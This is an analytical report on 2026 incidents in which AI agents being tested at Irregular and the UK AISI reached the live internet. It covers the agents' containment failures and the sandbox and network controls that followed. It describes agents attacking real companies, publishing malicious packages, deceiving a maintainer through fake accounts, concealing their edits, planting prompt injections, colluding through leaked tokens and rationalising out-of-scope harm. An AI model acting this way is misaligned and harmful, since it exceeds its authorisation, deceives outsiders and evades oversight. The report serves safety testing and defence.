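Adding up the four developers' figures doesn't give a reliable count of victims. Irregular says that different models attacked the domain with the matching name, so some of the developers' cases probably involve the same victim. Opus 4.7 found users with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the system it had broken into, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there.

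### One scenario or several, and who left the connection open

Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", the malicious-employee test. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and that the fourth happened in another challenge in the same environment.

Anthropic's account is more convincing because it describes tasks that have little in common. Irregular's post concentrates on the case where company names matched, and its account fits that case and OpenAI's well. The matching name explains how Opus 4.7 found its victim, but not why Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI.

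All the cases involved an open connection in Irregular's environments. In that sense, Irregular could reasonably say, when Google's case became public, that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports this statement and dates the incidents to May. That is correct for Google's case, but Anthropic's fourth case dates from January and the earliest of its other three from April. The fault therefore recurred, or went uncorrected, for at least four months.

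The companies also disagree about why the connection was open. OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration, which suggests that everyone wanted isolation but somebody set it up wrongly. Anthropic uses that word too, but also blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which suggests that the two companies expected different things. A source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

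If the source is right, somebody intended the tests to have internet access. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that neither company knew about the access, or with Irregular's statement that it was unintentional. One possible explanation is that Irregular's environment provided internet access for tests that needed it, and the access stayed on in tests whose prompts ruled it out. Irregular has defended internet access in some tests and plans to agree each setup more clearly with customers, which gives this explanation some support. But the claim about realism comes from one unnamed person, and none of the companies has described the faulty setting in enough detail to settle the question.

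### A supplier's mistake or the models' bad judgement?

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in how the tests were set up, not in how the models behaved. Constantin similarly argues that one misconfigured environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers losing control of four models would raise questions about what the models can do. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that keeping models off the internet during a test takes "basic control measures".

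None of the break-ins would have happened without the open connection, and Anthropic still says so. The models had instructions to attack something and false information about where they were.

Anthropic made operational mistakes too. The early Opus 4.6 would probably have stopped before it attacked anyone if Anthropic's command for ending the task had worked. Anthropic also accepts that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before the tests began. Meta blamed Irregular for its own case, but the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote a letter questioning Meta's containment and how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

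Irregular goes further and says that its incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real website lacked several common security practices and most leading models could easily have exploited it. This is a good argument about capabilities, since the break-in took little skill, but a poor one about behaviour, because an easy break-in doesn't explain why a model would attack a company it had recognised as real.

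In July, Anthropic relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, where they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. After further experiments, it found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

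The clearest evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 was able to recognise real systems but rarely did so in the middle of its task. Anthropic showed the model's tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% out of context and 31% during the period when it was considering whether the systems were real.

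Anthropic also interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that had fallen to almost zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers, up from 13%.

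In a third set of experiments, Anthropic tested what would have made the models stop. It cut a transcript off at a critical moment, changed something in it and let the model continue from there, many times.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs that the target was real | Acted outside the sandbox about as often as before (around 45%) |
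| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the scope | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Research model | Nothing, at the point where it had originally stopped | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
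| Research model | Offered a permitted way to end the task after the target had shut down | Gave up within four turns in every replay |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Approached the real site about as often as before (67% instead of 69%) |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that forbade access | Approached it in 23% of replays, mostly just to read |
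| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator that forbade access | Never approached it |

The two released models seem to have failed for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It assumed that it had permission, and it backed off when something contradicted that assumption. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given the authorisation, it acknowledged every time that it had none. Mythos 5 kept going even when strong hints led it to write that the target might be real, and stopped only when the evidence was conclusive.

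The results also show how much the test setup mattered. A sentence about scope or a working way to give up might have prevented some of the attacks, and Anthropic suggested in July that a clearer prompt would probably have been enough. That is less certain because the reminder's effect faded. Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start would soon have been much more than three turns back. But Anthropic inserted its reminders after the model had started misbehaving, and an earlier warning might have prevented the misbehavior.

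All of these experiments have limitations. The replays begin with the model's own earlier misconduct, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results and couldn't check every grade by hand. It also examined the models' internal activity for signs of unstated doubt and found some in Mythos 5, but it calls those findings weak and inconclusive. The strongest objection is that much of a model's training does take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure where it is may tend to conclude that it is in one out of habit, without intending to deceive. Anthropic accepts that this is possible, but is still concerned that a model would treat aggressive actions as acceptable in a simulation when it can't reliably tell whether it is in one.

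Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's July count was 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But most runs never reached a real company, so these rates give little information about how often a model shows bad judgement when it finds one. When Anthropic replayed the moment just after Opus 4.7 discovered the real site, the model went ahead on its next turn in about 83% of replays. Anthropic chose that moment because the original run had gone wrong there, so the true rate for such situations may be lower, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 1 in 10,000.

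The incidents are poor evidence that more advanced models behave better. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of its three models had stopped on recognising a real target, which would fit that pattern, but it warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Later evidence supports the warning. The research model's decision to stop looks like luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, there was a 57% chance that it would still be attacking 100 actions later. The oldest of the four models, the early Opus 4.6, tried eight times to give up.

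Anthropic then ran a more controlled comparison, using simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rate was only 22% for Opus 4.7, even though it had attacked a real company in four runs. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates don't establish what the same models would do to a real company.

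Mythos 5 did behave unusually badly, and Anthropic thinks a training decision contributed. It had trained one version with tasks that reward the model for accepting that something can't be done, and another without them. The two scored about the same on its safety tests at the time, and employees found the second much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls removing those tasks a mistake. Mythos 5 also behaved worse than other models in later analyses of a separate test at AISI. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that it started an attack on a real software project in 83% of replays from one point in the test, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

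The operational failure explains how the models reached real companies, and bad judgement explains much of what Anthropic's models did there. OpenAI, Meta and Google have not published comparable analyses, so their models' judgement is much harder to assess. OpenAI says its model mistook the real website for part of the simulation, and Google says much the same about Gemini. Anthropic also said this about Claude in July, but had to revise that account six weeks later.

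## What went wrong when the UK institute allowed internet access?

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access for a cyber evaluation that ran from 25 to 28 July 2026, whereas the agents in Irregular's tests should have been offline. Some of AISI's agents used the connection to attack and deceive real people. The connection worked as planned, so AISI had to find out why the agents misused it.

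### How AISI set up the test

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with one it already had. In the capture-the-flag exercise, according to OpenAI, the agents had to compromise three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag.

AISI had disabled the developers' misuse classifiers, as it usually does in cyber tests. No agent in this test broke out of its virtual-machine sandbox or tried to, and none tried to attack AISI, although agents often explore such an environment.

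The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI didn't intend the agents to attack anything outside the range, but it never told them what they could and couldn't do on the internet.

### What the agents did to outsiders

AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Many of the 19 were steps in the same plan. The worst Mythos 5 run had seven, according to a reader's summary of AISI's technical report posted under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

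In that run, the agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people will install. It searched GitHub, a public site for sharing code, for words related to the exercise and found an open-source project unrelated to the test. It proposed a change containing hidden malware and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer about the malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied the accusation, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and used a second account to contradict Demir. According to a summary of its reasoning published by AISI, it planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own reply, "so it reads as independent feedback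 rather than coordinated". The maintainer refused the code.

The agent also emailed two maintainers under invented names and made five file transfers to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One outsider was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly had access to.

Mythos 5 also targeted AI systems by planting prompt injections, hidden instructions meant to make someone else's AI assistant do something its user didn't ask for. In a separate run, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the model created 145 code repositories on GitHub. Malicious package data from them ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service. This didn't compromise GitHub itself, because those containers exist to run untrusted code in isolation.

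Agents in different runs also began to work together. One left public messages, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. The agent with the 145 repositories exposed an access token, which works like a password. Agents in other runs found the token, took control of the account and used a shared repository as a message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a token that another developer's agent had left in public, to check whether a machine inside the range was contacting GitHub. In its second out-of-scope action, it made a server holding attack code for software on the range reachable from the internet, but the setup didn't work.

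AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person. At AISI, Claude tried to coordinate with other agents and to conceal what it had done. Anthropic says Claude attempted neither in the four incidents at Irregular.

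### How often each model did it

Nine of the 10 affected runs used Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share affected | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

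The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more uncertain than the table suggests. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but once one agent had left accounts and a token in public, agents in other runs could use them. A single early act may therefore have added to the count in several runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's first out-of-scope action started from what another agent had left behind. The runs also used two different ranges, and some had a faulty prompt, so the 43 Mythos 5 runs were not repeats of one experiment.

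The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would have about a 13% chance of completing nine without an incident.

### The causes AISI gives

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent kept looking for ways to finish its task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but the prompt did tell it to try different methods and said "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". After reading the prompt, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. Mythos 5 captured no flag in any of its affected runs, according to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog.

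An instruction to persist can't explain why the models behaved so differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later AISI test in which a sample prompt contains the same sentence. AISI built 100 simulated exercises and started each agent with a record of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to.

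When Mythos 5 did not attack in these exercises, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account, while Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. This suggests that Mythos 5 would attack more often if attacking were easier.

The comparison probably makes the newer Claude models look better than they are. They often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment and may have behaved better as a result, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

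The second cause AISI identifies is the difficulty of the task, which AISI made worse by mistake. According to the reader's summary, it gave agents the old range's instructions in some runs on the new, harder range. The agents wrongly concluded that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Three of Anthropic's four incidents at Irregular fit this explanation, because they too began after the model had got stuck.

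But some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't explain those cases. Mythos 5's training may partly explain them, because it lacked tasks that reward giving up when a task is impossible.

AISI also blames the unrestricted internet access. This is the easiest cause to establish, because none of the 19 actions could have happened without a connection. The connection that let agents download tools also let them open accounts, send emails and publish code. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier, less capable models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It has since tightened its network controls.

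Internet access doesn't explain why agents targeted people, since 112 runs involved no out-of-scope action. The disabled misuse classifiers, which Out-Law lists among five possible factors in the technical report, don't explain this either, because blocking an attack doesn't make a model less likely to try it. The classifiers might still have blocked some of the attacks. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have stopped the three main incidents at Irregular, though those attacks were different.

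The last cause is that nobody explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave acceptably, needed such an instruction. In the worst run, the off-limits systems the agent had noted were all part of the test network. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a list like that would never include an unrelated programmer, so his absence from it didn't give the agent permission to attack him. A human professional would understand that an exercise against three named networks doesn't authorise an attack on a stranger.

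An explicit ban would probably have helped, though not every time. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in simulation, Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 trials, despite notes stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the authorised targets. When they added a direct ban on attacking to a summary of earlier work, it stopped in 22 of 25. A developer or tester would normally put the ban in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

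### What Mythos 5 believed about its targets

In August, AISI said it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people. The model had taken care to make its second account look independent, which makes sense only if it expected someone to be suspicious. But it also called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this by changing the information given to the model. A long run eventually produces more text than the model can process at once, so the software replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the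 exercise and that the agent was on the live internet. Then they either let the model continue, with every outside service simulated, or asked it about the maintainer.

When asked, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope if it had about four clarifications. But its behaviour while working on the task didn't change, and it still attacked with all 16 clarifications in place.

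The reasons Mythos 5 gave were also poor. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often pointed to a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to have a solution and the other routes looked blocked. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that the designers intended the attack.

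Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. The model also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. A second model reviewed the evidence that emerged during 25 of these trials. It judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 trials and supported a link in one.

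The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reaches whichever conclusion makes it acceptable to finish the task. On 31 August, Anthropic used the same term for both this incident and its own, and also cited a willingness to take harmful actions and a failure of operational security.

This is good evidence that Mythos 5 didn't make an honest mistake, but it doesn't prove that the model knew the truth. The experiments rely on what the model wrote in its reasoning or answers, which nobody can check against an independent record of what it believed. They also took place in simulations, although Mythos 5 rarely questioned whether the simulated results were genuine. METR is to review the transcripts independently.

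Other models showed the same inconsistency. Järviniemi and colleagues compared the answers and behaviour of seven models in detail. All but Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the rest. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, which may be why other models did worse here than in the replays Kumari reported.

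### Why the rate was so much higher than in Irregular's tests

AISI's rate of about 1 run in 12 is far above Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000, and about 1,900 times Anthropic's July rate of 1 in 23,500. But most of the difference between AISI and Anthropic could come from what each counted.

Anthropic counted cases in which Claude got into a real third party's systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts. Few if any of AISI's 19 actions would meet Anthropic's standard, because the malicious code never entered the project and GPT-5.6 Sol's server didn't work. Anthropic's later, wider search found no other cases as severe as its four, but there may have been failed or minor attempts that AISI would have counted.

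The runs in the two totals also differ. Anthropic's total counts every run that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes as "potentially Internet-capable". The models in Anthropic's incidents had been told they were offline, so a model that believed this had no reason to try the connection. AISI's agents were given internet access to use in the exercise. AISI's total also comes from a single difficult exercise, with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol making up 64% of the runs. Anthropic's covers a much larger collection of evaluations, and an agent that solves an easy task in the intended way doesn't need to look for another route.

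AISI also searched more closely than Anthropic did. It reviewed its 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, while Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search its much larger set and missed the fourth incident as a result.

AISI's figure, though imprecise, is more relevant to a tester who plans to give a capable agent a very hard task and open internet access. Anthropic's figure is closer to the average chance, across many kinds of task, that a run with an accidental internet connection ends in a break-in. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

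## How is a test kept apart from real systems?

Nobody can yet predict how often a capable agent will attack outsiders, so a test environment must protect them whatever the agent tries. After its July incident, AISI wrote that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. AISI had released tools and guidance for this in August 2025, almost a year earlier. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published by AISI, describes a protocol that divides isolation into three parts: the tools the agent can use, the barrier between its sandbox and the host computer, and the systems it can reach over the network.

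A test can protect the organisation running it better than it protects everyone else, as happened at AISI and Anthropic. In July, AISI's agents stayed inside their virtual machines but attacked strangers over the open network. Anthropic's test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, yet its models broke into other companies. Part of the reason, according to Irregular, is that most security systems defend an organisation against attackers, and few tools exist to protect outsiders from an AI attacker operating inside the organisation.

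### Tools and host

A language model only produces text, so a separate program has to read its requests and carry them out on a computer. Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, keeps this program outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into the sandbox to run. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect manual, work such as running shell commands very often needs an isolated environment like this. Without one, the model's commands would run next to the tester's files and passwords. Hawk, METR's system for running evaluations, will not start a test set up that way, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*.

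Taking a tool away is the simplest restriction. An agent that can't run commands can't attack a server, but a cyber test has to let it run commands, so removing tools can't do much there. It still matters for one kind of tool that testers could easily overlook, web search or code execution that some developers run on their own servers. The sandbox's network rules don't apply to those servers, so an agent in a sealed sandbox may still be able to read the web. METR advises testers to treat such a tool as network access and leave it off in high-risk tests. Hawk can reject an agent's requests to use one. The error message doesn't mention the setting that would allow the request, because the model under test may read the message.

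The host barrier limits the damage if an agent takes over its sandbox. A container, the cheapest kind of sandbox to run, has its own files and programs but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent that takes over that kernel controls everything else on the machine, including other tests. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. AISI's toolkit offers containers for getting started, a system for managing many containers in more complex environments, and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. METR's "strict" setting puts either a small virtual machine or a substitute kernel between the agent and the host.

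Better protection can make tests slower. In METR's most tightly controlled virtual machines, each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. A loop that launches programs one after another started about 35 a second with this wait and about 410 without it. METR's hardened sandboxes also can't use graphics processors, the chips that run most AI software. A test that needs one has to run in an ordinary container, and METR recommends making up for the weaker protection by blocking internet access, monitoring the agent more closely or requiring human approval of its actions.

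A sandbox can also reveal more to the agent inside it than the tester intended. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. Such leaks can make test results unreliable even if the agent never leaves the sandbox, because an agent that detects it is inside a testing institute can infer that it is probably being tested and may behave differently.

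### Four ways to set up the network

The network layer protects outsiders most directly. Testers secure it with egress control, meaning the network itself limits which outside addresses a test machine can contact. They can choose among four basic designs.

| Design | Protection | Loss of realism | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Outsiders are out of reach | The agent can't look things up, fetch tools or use cloud services | Someone may have left a connection open by mistake |
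| Approved list of addresses | Only the approved sites are within reach | Most of the web is missing, along with services an attacker might rent | The agent may misuse an approved site or defeat the software that enforces the list |
| Simulated internet | Outsiders are out of reach, but the agent can act as if they were not | Simulated sites and people may be unconvincing | The model may notice, and behave differently on the real internet |
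| Open access | Only the tester's own systems have protection | Very little | The agent can act against anyone online |

AISI used the first design for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, and ran every test with the internet off. It published the results in December 2026. The range imitates the well-defended network of a fictional research company, and AISI did not deliberately build in a way through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents started on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools. They built or repaired other tools themselves. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A test without an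 internet connection can therefore still be hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones.

Zero Energy also had a configuration error, a router fault that let the agents pass off their connections as internal and reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them. AISI had built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security architecture, so expert preparation doesn't rule out such mistakes. Because the range was offline, the error made the results harder to interpret but gave the agents no way to reach outsiders, whereas a configuration error at Irregular exposed real companies.

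The first design fails when the connection isn't actually off, as in Irregular's tests. One remedy is to make the person who launches the test responsible for its network settings. At METR's strict level, an individual task's settings can't turn on internet access. If a task is set to use a connection that the overall settings don't allow, Hawk stops the launch with an error. That would catch some misunderstandings between a tester and a developer before any agent starts work. At METR's "standard" level, which is the default, each task's settings still determine whether it has internet access.

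A list of approved sites suits a test in which the agent needs only a few particular sites. At METR's strict level, the tester normally names each site exactly, and the agent can reach it only through the two channels that ordinary web traffic uses. METR's example approves two addresses belonging to PyPI, the registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package. Uploading to a site may be dangerous even if downloading from it is safe. This is also true of GitHub, where AISI's agents opened accounts and proposed malicious code. The tester therefore also has to limit what the agent can send to approved sites, and METR's system can restrict the kinds of request that each site receives.

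Even so, a short list of allowed sites would have made Mythos 5's attack much harder. If the list had contained only PyPI, the model could not have reached an email provider to get the address it needed to open an account.

The software that enforces the list can also fail. In the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, the unknown flaw was in the software that delivered program downloads, so the agent got out through a permitted route. Testers can reduce this risk by approving fewer routes and keeping the enforcing software out of the agent's reach. In METR's most tightly controlled setup, this software runs outside the agent's virtual machine, so an agent with full control of that machine still can't add a site to the list. But the agent has to exchange data with the software, and an unknown flaw there could let the agent out.

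### What a simulated internet can show

In a simulated internet, software imitates the websites, services and people that an agent might contact. The agent can try to open an account, publish code or deceive a programmer, and the tester can see what it does without putting anyone at risk.

AISI used this method on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, with the misuse classifiers switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so it began where agents had gone wrong in July. Astra then looked for outside software to attack, wrote malicious code and invented identities to submit it under. It sent harmless contributions first and used other false identities to post in support, until the simulated reviewer accepted the code.

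Astra completed such a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues later found the same ranking in their own simulated exercises. The agreement is reassuring, but both sets of tests reproduced the July situation, so they could share the same faults.

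The test shows that a tester can observe this behaviour without exposing outsiders to it. In July, AISI learned from attacks on real people how Mythos 5 treated strangers. In September, it learned how Astra treated them before the public release, without involving a live system. A tester can also watch a simulated attack through to the end. On the real internet, a responsible tester has to interrupt the attack, and so can't find out whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

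AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be simulation awareness, where a model notices signs that its surroundings are artificial and behaves differently. The model may behave better than it would in reality because it suspects a test, or attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Astra usually noticed that the results in Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises were fabricated. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

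A low failure rate in a simulation is also weak evidence that a model is safe. In a September update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI knew what to simulate because Mythos 5 had already attacked a software project, but it says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open problem.

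Simulated internets could also make accidents worse. At Irregular, the research model concluded that the real internet was a sealed replica and attacked a real company. That conclusion becomes more reasonable as testers build convincing replicas more often. A simulation therefore needs the same network controls as a test with no connection. If a real connection stays open behind the simulated one, the agent has even more reason to treat the real people it finds as part of the exercise.

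### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular argues that a test without controlled internet access gives a less accurate picture of what real attackers could do with the model. The test is meant to reduce the risk of misuse after release, and an unrealistic test does this badly. Irregular accepts that internet access may let models go beyond the limits of the test.

The lack of internet access matters most when a model fails a test. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy offline, but an attacker could let it search for technical documentation or download a specialised tool, and nobody knows whether that would have been enough. A developer that relied on the offline result might release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Internet access matters much less when a model succeeds offline, as the two Astra models did, because the developer already knows the model has the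 ability.

Zero Energy shows another drawback of isolation. AISI noted that few companies now keep their entire network on their own premises, since most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Testers can imitate some of those services, but doing so takes work, and they have little time for it just before a launch.

But an attacker may use the internet in several ways, such as to look up information, download tools, rent servers and open accounts, or contact people. A tester can provide the information and tools through an approved list, or copy them onto the agent's machine beforehand. Simulated services can stand in for rented servers and accounts. Only open access provides the reactions of real companies and people, and the tester has no right to experiment on them without their consent. Irregular's argument therefore supports giving agents some of what the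 internet offers, but not letting them contact anyone.

Irregular doesn't say how much scores fall when the connection is off. A tester could find out by giving the same model the same exercise twice, once offline and once with access to an approved list of sites. If the scores barely differed, the offline version would be enough. If they differed a lot, the tester could check the transcripts to see which sites the agent had used, and approve only those.

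AISI's position on internet access has changed. In 2025 it gave existing sandboxes' lack of internet access as one of its reasons for building the toolkit. By July 2026, open access was standard in its cyber tests, although all its other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the cyber agents had run without any network restrictions, and not at all surprised that they had attacked real targets. AISI now requires teams to justify internet access each time, and is building network controls into its cyber ranges that aim to keep the realism the tests need.

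This is the better rule, because somebody has to state why the agent needs the connection. A team that needs one download site will find it hard to justify access to every email provider as well. The rule also prompts a new decision for each new model, whereas AISI decided to accept the risk when models were less capable. Other testers would give up little by adopting it. Anthropic says that most of its cyber evaluations already run without a connection, and METR's sandboxes are offline unless someone opts in.

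Irregular has promised an open white paper on best practices for such evaluations, including a discussion of standards for internet access before release. Common standards would help because developers and testers have had to work out the terms for each test, and in Irregular's case they misunderstood each other. In a post on 12 October 2026, AISI set out the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need. It also plans to strengthen network isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test starting positions both inside and outside the simulated network.

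### Why a prompt is no barrier

A network rule blocks a forbidden connection regardless of the agent's reasoning. An instruction in the prompt is less reliable because the model interprets it along with the rest of its input, and may lose track of it, misread it or conclude that it doesn't apply.

In its simulation, AISI tried a stricter prompt that limited the agent to listed local systems, but Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed a supply-chain attack on simulated internet targets. According to Punto Informatico, the model sometimes attacked even though it had been told there was no internet connection, justifying the attack as harmless or not prohibited.

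Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A tester can prevent such attacks by making the automated reply a refusal, but only if the model asks first and accepts the answer.

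A false statement in the prompt, like Anthropic's claim that there was no internet access, can do more harm than saying nothing. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had correctly said it was online. A tester should therefore describe the internet connection only after checking it, and leave the description out if any doubt remains.

Clear instructions are still worth writing because a direct ban usually stopped Mythos 5 in the trials by Järviniemi and colleagues. But the ban failed in 3 of 25 trials, and at that rate about 12 of every 100 agents that reached that point would attack someone. Only restrictions on the network can block the attempts that instructions don't prevent.

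### A check before launch

Several of the 2026 failures were simple enough that a tester could have found them before the test began. Suppose a tester has built an exercise around an invented freight company. The agent starts on one machine and has to break into the company's web server, then use that server to reach a database that contains the flag. It may download tools from one approved site but should not be able to reach anything else outside the exercise.

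An engineer first checks the connections. From each of the three machines, the engineer tries to reach outside addresses that the tester owns, using both domain names and IP addresses and more than the usual web channels. All of these attempts should fail. The agent's machine should be able to reach the approved site, but the other two should not. Two of Anthropic's models got online through the machines they were attacking, and checking only the agent's machine would miss that route. The engineer also confirms that the developer has turned off any web search that runs on the developer's servers.

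Next, the engineer looks for real counterparts to everything the exercise invents. A search for the freight company's name should turn up no real business, and its web address should belong to nobody else. The tester can use an address ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet, but an agent that searches for the company by name could still find a real firm with a similar name. The engineer also has to check product names, employees' email addresses and software packages. Checking only the company name would not have caught the package name that Mythos 5 used for its malware.

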